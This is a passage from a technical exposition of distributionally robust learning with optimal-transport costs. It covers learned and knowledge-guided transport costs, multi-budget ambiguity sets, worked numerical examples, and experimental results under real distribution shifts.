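Distances between raw inputs can be a poor guide to which changes are likely. Shifting a photograph one pixel sideways can change thousands of pixel values, although the picture looks the same. One remedy is to compute features Φ(x), perhaps with a trained neural network, and set the cost to the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′). If a one-pixel shift barely changes the features, its cost is low and even a small ball covers it.

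Blanchet and colleagues give an example in which the data lie along a curve. The curve bends so that examples of opposite classes are close in the plane but far apart along the curve. If the cost is straight-line distance, the adversary can move an example across the gap to where the other class is normally found, using little of its budget. If the cost follows the curve, a small budget goes mostly to variation of the kind already present in the data, and the resulting ball does not cover shifts that leave the curve or jump across the gap.

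For images, the same approach can miss adversarial examples. Tiny pixel changes can alter a network's features a great deal, so a small ball defined by feature distance may exclude such attacks.

Different inputs may also have the same features Φ(x), and moving between them then has zero cost, as can happen under a Mahalanobis distance that ignores a feature. This does no harm if the model uses only Φ(x). Blanchet and colleagues rule out zero-cost moves by assuming that Φ is continuous and one-to-one.

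The dual-norm penalty still applies when the model is linear in the features, but it may be too large, because some feature vectors don't correspond to any input. Let Φ(x) = (x, x²), let the score be −x², and suppose all the data are at x = 0. No input has a score above 0, so no shift can raise the average score. The penalty nevertheless equals r under the ℓ2 distance, because it includes the feature vector (0, −r), which no input can produce since x² is never negative. Ichiba and Shi (2026), in *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport*, accept an upper bound of this kind because they can compute it from the nominal distribution alone.

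### Separate budgets for separate changes

With a single budget, the adversary can always make less of one kind of change and more of another. Suppose a learner expects an average error of at most 0.1 in one feature and 0.5 in another. An ℓ1 ball of radius 0.6 covers both errors together but also allows an average error of 0.6 in the first feature alone. With weights β = (2, 1), the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

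Ichiba and Shi use several cost functions c_1, …, c_k with separate budgets r_1, …, r_k. A distribution belongs to the ambiguity set if a single transport plan keeps the average of every c_j within r_j. In the example, the costs are the absolute changes in the two features. The average score can rise by at most 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, and in general by at most

Σ_j |β_j| r_j

This is a lasso penalty with a separate coefficient for each weight, set by how much the corresponding feature is expected to change. The set excludes any shift that exceeds even one limit. For example, it excludes a shift with an average error of 0.2 in the first feature, even if the second feature has no error.

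Requiring a single plan to meet all the limits affects which shifts are covered. Suppose half of the training data is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), while half of the new data is at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0). Each feature has the same distribution as before, so one plan can leave the first feature unchanged and another can leave the second unchanged. But the relation between the features has reversed, so any single plan has to change one of them by 1 for every data point. If each budget could use its own plan, this shift would be allowed even with both budgets at zero, whereas with a common plan the two budgets must add up to at least 1.

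The dual has a separate price λ_j for each budget. For positive budgets and an upper semicontinuous loss with a finite expectation under the nominal distribution, Ichiba and Shi prove that the worst case is

inf_{λ ≥ 0} { Σ_j λ_j r_j + E_P̂[ sup_z ( ℓ(z) − Σ_j λ_j c_j(z, Ẑ) ) ] }

If any c_j is infinite for a move, that move stays forbidden even when λ_j is zero.

Ichiba and Shi apply their method to financial models of how a price develops over time. They describe each price path by a list of numbers called its signature, which includes the overall change and quantities related to the average level, and they give each number its own budget. A budget for the final price alone would leave the path to it unconstrained, and the path can matter as much as the final price. They cite a case in which two models give matching prices for ordinary options but differ by more than 40% on a knockout option,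 which loses its value if the price crosses a barrier.

Similar ideas appeared earlier in robust optimisation, which protects against a set of altered data sets instead of a set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Learning* describes a linear regression problem in which each feature's column of data can change up to its own limit, and the penalty is again a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It also describes classifiers with one limit on how far each input can move and another on how many labels can be wrong. Someone who trusts the sensors but not the labellers can tighten the first limit and relax the second.

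## Choosing the cost from data or prior knowledge

The costs in the last section reflected beliefs about the shift, such as which instrument is reliable or whether labels can change. A learner without firm beliefs can try to estimate the cost from the training data or derive it from an existing model for a related problem.

### Fitting a cost to pairs of examples

Blanchet and colleagues borrow a technique from metric learning, a field that fits distances to examples of what should count as close. For a classification problem with two labels, the procedure is:

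1. Standardise the features.
2. Use nearest neighbours to find pairs of examples that are close together and have the same label. Call this set M. Pairs with different labels form another set, N.
3. Fit a matrix Λ that brings the pairs in M close together while keeping the pairs in N apart.
4. Use the squared Mahalanobis distance d_Λ² as the cost of changing the features, and make it infinitely expensive to change a label.
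5. Train the robust model with several radii and keep the one that does best in five-fold cross-validation.

Step 3 solves

minimise Σ_M d_Λ(x_i, x_j)² subject to Σ_N d_Λ(x_i, x_j)² ≥ 1

over positive semidefinite matrices Λ. As noted earlier, the solution puts all its weight on one direction.

For example, suppose there are two features, and the squared differences within same-label pairs add up to 0.1 for feature 1 and 0.4 for feature 2, with cross terms that cancel. Suppose also that there are two pairs with different labels, one differing by 1 in feature 1 only and the other by 1 in feature 2 only. The problem is then to minimise 0.1Λ₁₁ + 0.4Λ₂₂ subject to Λ₁₁ + Λ₂₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is Λ₁₁ = 1 and Λ₂₂ = 0. Changes to feature 2 therefore have zero transport cost, so the worst-case loss is infinite unless the model gives feature 2 a weight of zero. With 30 features, the model could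 use only one direction.

Xing and colleagues, whose 2002 method this step adapts, add up unsquared distances in the constraint. In the example, the constraint becomes √Λ₁₁ + √Λ₂₂ ≥ 1, and the solution is √Λ₁₁ = 0.8 and √Λ₂₂ = 0.2. A change of 1 then has length 0.8 in feature 1 and 0.2 in feature 2. By the Mahalanobis formula from the last section, the penalty is the radius times

√((1.25 β₁)² + (5 β₂)²)

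so the learner can still use feature 2, but its weight counts four times as heavily.

For losses without such a formula, Blanchet and colleagues solve the dual by stochastic gradient descent. The dual includes a maximum over possible destinations for each training point, which is hard to differentiate. They replace it with a smooth approximation, computed from random destinations and weighted towards the best ones. With k features and a small enough smoothing parameter ε, the approximation is below the true maximum by at most kε log(1/ε).

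### Results on small samples

The experiments used six data sets from the public UCI repository, with only 20 to 150 training points each. Blanchet and colleagues split each data set at random 200 times and averaged the results. The table compares ℓ1-penalized logistic regression with robust logistic regression that uses the learned cost. Loss is the average logistic loss on test data, and accuracy is the percentage of test examples classified correctly.

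| Data set | Features | Training points | Loss, ℓ1 | Loss, learned cost | Accuracy, ℓ1 | Accuracy, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 30 | 40 | 0.428 | 0.126 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| BN | 4 | 20 | 0.340 | 0.275 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| QSAR | 30 | 80 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Magic | 10 | 30 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| MB | 20 | 30 | 0.910 | 0.613 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| SB | 56 | 150 | 0.588 | 0.333 | 81.1 | 88.7 |

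The learned cost gives a lower loss on all six data sets and better accuracy on four. It is about one percentage point less accurate on BN, and the two methods are almost equally accurate on MB. A version that also applies the cost to quadratic transformations of the features closes the gap on BN, raising accuracy to 93.1% and lowering the loss to 0.194.

Some of the improvement in loss probably comes from a weak baseline. A model with all its weights at zero predicts 50% for every example and has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. The ℓ1 method does worse than this on QSAR and MB, so its penalty must have been too small there.

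The comparison also changes both the norm and the weighting. An ℓ1 penalty corresponds to an ℓ∞ transport cost, while the learned cost is a weighted version of ℓ2. The experiments don't include a baseline with the plain ℓ2 cost, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from learning Λ and how much from changing the norm.

More importantly, the training and test points are random parts of the same data set, so there is no distribution shift. The results show that a learned cost can reduce overfitting in small samples, but not that it protects a model after deployment.

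### Which directions a learned cost protects

Blanchet and colleagues want moves that strongly affect performance to have a high transport cost. If the label depends only on feature 1, the fitted matrix should assign a high cost to changing feature 1 and a low cost to changing feature 2. The penalty then falls mainly on β₂, as in adaptive regularisation. This is a good way to reduce overfitting because β₂ can only pick up noise.

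A high cost for moving examples along informative features can also be justified under distribution shift. Since labels are fixed, a large move along such a feature breaks its relation to the label. For instance, the adversary could raise a healthy patient's tumour marker to a level typical of cancer while the label stays "healthy". If the relation between marker and disease is stable, such data will never occur, so it makes sense to use a high cost to keep them out of the ball.

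But if the informative feature does shift, the learner has little protection against the shift that affects its scores most. With the lengths of 0.8 and 0.2 from the example and a Wasserstein radius of 0.2, the ball covers a shift of the whole sample by 1 in feature 2, but only by 0.25 in feature 1. Suppose the trained weights are (2, 0.2). A shift of 1 in feature 2 then changes each score by only 0.2. A shift of 1 in feature 1, which could come from a recalibrated instrument, changes each score by 2 and lies far outside the ball.

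We can't tell from the training labels which case applies, because a feature can predict the label for reasons that don't hold in other data. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to a scanner that produces brighter images. Brightness then predicts disease, so the fitted transport cost is high for changes in brightness, and the learned model can rely on brightness. At a hospital with a single scanner, the relation disappears. An ℓ2 cost would at least have penalised reliance on brightness as heavily as reliance on any other feature.

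To protect against shift, the cost should reflect how much each feature varies between environments among examples with the same label. Estimating this variation requires data from several environments or outside knowledge about what stays stable.

### Hedging against wrong pairs

The fitted matrix also depends on whether the pairs are correct. Two neighbours may share a label by chance, or one label may be wrong. In *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) guard against this with a further worst case. They assume that only a share α of the pairs is correct and, since they don't know which ones, fit Λ to the least favourable selection.

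The algorithm starts with the ordinary Euclidean distance. It selects the fraction α of same-label pairs that are farthest apart and the fraction α of different-label pairs that are closest together. It refits Λ to these pairs, then repeats both steps until Λ converges. Another version uses triplets, each requiring one example to be closer to a second than to a third, and keeps the triplets that violate this requirement most.

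The rule is deliberately pessimistic. A pair wrongly placed in M will often be far apart, so the algorithm tends to keep it and discard pairs that already fit well. Classical robust methods would more likely drop the pairs that fit worst, on the assumption that those are the errors.

On the same six data sets, using pairs and α = 90%, the average test loss falls by at most 0.016. The more consistent benefit is less variation between random splits. On BC, the standard deviation of the loss falls from 0.034 to 0.023, and it falls on the other five data sets too. With α = 50% it falls further, to 0.015 on BC, but the average loss is then higher than without the hedge on all six data sets. (The paper defines α as the share of correct constraints in one place and of incorrect ones in another. The experiments follow the first definition.)

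This makes the estimated cost more stable, but it doesn't address the bright scanner problem, where all the pairs can be correct for the first hospital and still give a poor cost for the second.

### Taxing changes to an old prediction

Sometimes a learner has little data for its own task but can use a model trained on a large related data set. Let θ be the weights of this old model, so that θᵀx is its score for an input x. The method in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* makes it more expensive to change that score. With labels fixed, one of its costs for a move Δ is

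‖Δ‖₂² + τ (θᵀΔ)²

where τ ≥ 0 acts as a tax on changing the old score. If τ is infinite, the adversary can only make moves that leave the score unchanged.

For finite τ this is a Mahalanobis cost with Λ = I + τθθᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Inverting Λ gives the dual norm

√( ‖β‖₂² − (βᵀθ)² / (‖θ‖₂² + 1/τ) )

As τ grows, this approaches the distance from β to the nearest multiple of θ, min_a ‖β − aθ‖₂. In the limit, the adversary can only move perpendicular to θ, so its moves can change the score only through the component of β perpendicular to θ.

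With θ = (2, 1), β = (2, 2) and τ = 0, the dual norm is the ordinary length of β, about 2.83. At τ = 1, it is about 1.41. If the adversary can't change the old score at all, the dual norm is about 0.89, the distance from β to the closest multiple of θ, (2.4, 1.2).

This penalty pulls the new weights towards the line of multiples of the old model's weights, rather than towards zero as an ordinary penalty does. The old model can therefore be useful even if its scale or sign is wrong. At a very large radius, the learner just fits a multiple of the old model. With several old models, the penalty is the distance from β to the nearest linear combination of their weights. If these combinations include every possible β, the data cannot be moved and the method reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

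The paper tests the method on simulated data. In each run, the old model learns from 800 examples of a related task whose true weights have a chosen correlation with those of the new task. The table averages 100 runs of the version that forbids changes to the old score. It reports R², the share of variance explained, for regression and accuracy for classification. The rival methods also transfer knowledge from the related data, while the ordinary robust learner uses only the new data.

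| Task | Training points | Correlation | Knowledge-guided | Rival transfer method | Ordinary robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 50 | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.391 | 0.108 |
| Regression | 50 | 0.95 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.108 |
| Regression | 90 | 0.3 | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.758 |
| Classification | 20 | 0.3 | 58.7% | 58.5% | 56.5% |
| Classification | 20 | 0.95 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 56.5% |
| Classification | 80 | 0.3 | 58.3% | 58.4% | 65.4% |
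| Classification | 80 | 0.95 | 82.3% | 82.6% | 65.4% |

The gains are large when data are scarce, particularly in regression. But with 80 training points and a poor old model, the knowledge-guided classifier is about seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary robust one. Its accuracy at this correlation hardly changes between 20 and 80 training points, which suggests that it relies mostly on the old model.

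This is probably because no radius restores the ordinary penalty when τ is infinite. A large radius forces β close to a multiple of θ, and a small one leaves almost no regularisation, which is risky with 150 features. A finite τ would avoid this, because lowering it towards zero brings back the ordinary cost. The paper tests finite τ only in regression, where it performs about as well as infinite τ.

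Other methods sometimes outperform the knowledge-guided method in regression too. With three equally relevant old models, 50 training points and a correlation of 0.7, the knowledge-guided method explains 56.5% of the variance and the competing method explains 62.8%. As in the earlier experiments, the test data come from the same distribution as the new training data.

### Whether these costs are metrics

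The paper correctly remarks that none of its costs is a metric on the data. All of them can be infinite, and the squared ones also violate the triangle inequality. For example, with θ = (2, 1) and τ = 1, changing the first feature by 1 has a cost of 1 + 4 = 5, but changing it by 2 has a cost of 20, which is more than the total of 10 for two changes of 1.

But the square root of the discrepancy can still be an extended metric. For a finite tax τ and a fixed label, the square root of the cost is the Mahalanobis distance with Λ = I + τθθᵀ, which is a metric on the features because Λ is positive definite. In the example, √20 = 2√5, so the triangle inequality holds with equality. By the theorem on powers of the discrepancy, OT_c^(1/2) is therefore an extended metric. It is an ordinary metric among distributions with the same label proportions and finite second moments.

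The same holds when changes to the old score are forbidden. If each move in a series leaves the score unchanged, the whole series does too, so permitted moves cannot add up to a forbidden one. Wang, Si and Liu (2026) make the point directly for a more general version in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, where they describe the cost on the features as the square of a norm or extended norm.

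The original definition also allows penalties that aren't quadratic, and for some of these no root of the discrepancy is a metric. This happens when the penalty grows exponentially with the change in the old score, just as it does with the exponential cost on the line.

### Representations that stay stable between populations

Wang and colleagues extend the method to several directions θ_1, …, θ_m, each with its own tax τ_j. Together, the scores θ_jᵀx form a representation of the input, a short summary that should keep most of what is useful for prediction. The directions could come from models of other populations or related tasks. For the ℓ2 norm, the penalty becomes the radius, measured as a Wasserstein distance, times

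min_a √( ‖β − Σ_j a_j θ_j‖₂² + Σ_j a_j²/τ_j )

A high τ_j lets the learner use direction θ_j almost without penalty, and the learner ignores θ_j when τ_j = 0. Cross-validation sets each τ_j, so the learner can disregard directions that don't help. For smaller problems, the radius comes from the method described earlier for covering the optimal parameter.

Suppose each population's true weights consist of a shared part inside the representation and random deviations. Wang and colleagues build a region that contains the current population's weights with, say, 95% probability. A higher penalty makes this region narrower inside the representation and wider outside it. They guarantee that if future weights deviate only outside the representation, the region is more likely to contain them as the penalty rises. The method keeps its advantage over the ordinary cost when there are also deviations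 inside the representation, if these are small enough.

In simulations with many source models, Wang and colleagues tested predictions on future populations in 12 settings. Their method had the lowest error in every setting, averaging 16.0% less than the best rival and 25.7% less than an ordinary transport ball. The weights varied as much per direction inside the representation as outside it, so these gains didn't depend on the shift avoiding the representation. Conditions in the tests of the confidence region favoured the method more, with deviations inside the representation at most 0.3 times as large as those outside. None of these tests concentrates the shift inside the representation, where the high cost gives the least protection.

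Wang and colleagues also predicted the levels of nine surface proteins in human bone marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes. They used 360 cells from a target batch for training and validation, and four other batches as sources. For more than half of the proteins, their method's R² was over 0.1 higher than that of an ordinary transport ball. The test cells also came from the target batch, so the experiment again measures how well the method learns from a few target examples supplemented by source data, rather than how well it predicts in a new batch.

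### Fitting the cost to the decision

Other recent work adjusts the cost based on the quality of the resulting decisions. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) trains the transport cost together with the decision, using the robust loss as feedback. This approach is meant to avoid the separate fitting step of earlier methods and allow more flexible costs than a Mahalanobis distance.

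Minimising the worst-case loss is not enough to choose the cost, because raising the cost of every move lowers that loss. Training would give every move infinite cost, which reduces the problem to empirical risk minimisation. Another constraint must limit the cost, such as a requirement on which distributions the ball must contain.

*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) learns the cost by adjusting a matrix Λ according to how well a controller performs. It keeps a finite-sample guarantee by relating the learned distance to the ordinary Wasserstein distance. If the learned distance is never more than k times the ordinary one, a learned ball of radius kr contains the ordinary ball of radius r. Whenever the ordinary ball contains the source distribution, so does the learned one, even if the same data determined Λ. However, a large k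 can make the learned ball very big.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how much the choice of cost can matter. PCA finds a low-dimensional subspace that minimizes the mean squared distance to the data. Moving a point by t increases its distance from any subspace by at most t. Under a squared ℓ2 cost with radius r, the argument used for linear regression then gives a worst-case root mean square distance of R + √r, where R is the root mean square distance on the sample. Since √r is the same for every subspace, robust PCA gives the same subspace as ordinary PCA at every radius.

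*Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) starts from this equivalence and estimates a transport cost that differs by direction. Variation in directions with a low transport cost then gets more weight, which can change the best subspace.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem for decisions based on forecasts. A cost fixed in advance may need a large radius to cover forecast errors whose shape differs from the ball's. For example, if errors reach 1 in one direction and 0.1 in all others, an ℓ2 ball large enough for the first direction allows errors ten times too large in the others, which makes the decision too cautious.

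### Robust learners under real shifts

Most transport-based classifiers described here fix the labels and move only the features. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied how well this approach matches real shifts in tabular data. They trained models on data from one state, city or year and tested them on another, using five data sets on topics such as income, health insurance and traffic. They compared 22 methods, including robust ones, in more than 86,000 configurations.

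They split each drop in accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and labels. To separate the two, they compared the populations on inputs that are common in both. In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy dropped by more than eight percentage points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop.

The table shows five of their cases. The last column gives the R² of a straight-line fit between a configuration's accuracy on the original population and its accuracy on the new one.

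| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² between accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

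Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves, because large natural shifts in the inputs alone were rare in their data.

These results are a problem for default transport costs, which usually keep labels fixed. As the newsletter example showed, such costs don't reflect how likely the relation between features and label is to change. Costs learned from labelled pairs can make this worse, since they favour features whose relation to the label looks strong in the training data.

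The last column also gives reason to doubt cross-validation as a way to choose between costs. In the first and third rows, accuracy on the original population only weakly predicts accuracy on the new one. A cost that performs best on held-out data from California may do poorly in Puerto Rico or Oregon.

The study found that robust methods were sensitive to their settings and that the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. A 2025 revision covered eight data sets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. Both versions show that robust training often fails to help under these shifts, but they compare broad families of methods, so they don't show which transport cost would do best.

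For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the most effective remedy Liu and colleagues found was adding a feature for how well a person speaks English, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. No transport cost on the original features could have supplied that information. They also found that even a small validation sample from the new population helps a great deal.

Such a sample could also help choose a cost. One could test this directly by training the same model under several costs, using a few labelled examples from the new population to select the cost and radius, and measuring accuracy on the rest. Suitable data already exist in the data sets of Liu and colleagues and in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which provides 15 classification tasks, each with its own shift, in areas including finance, education and health care.
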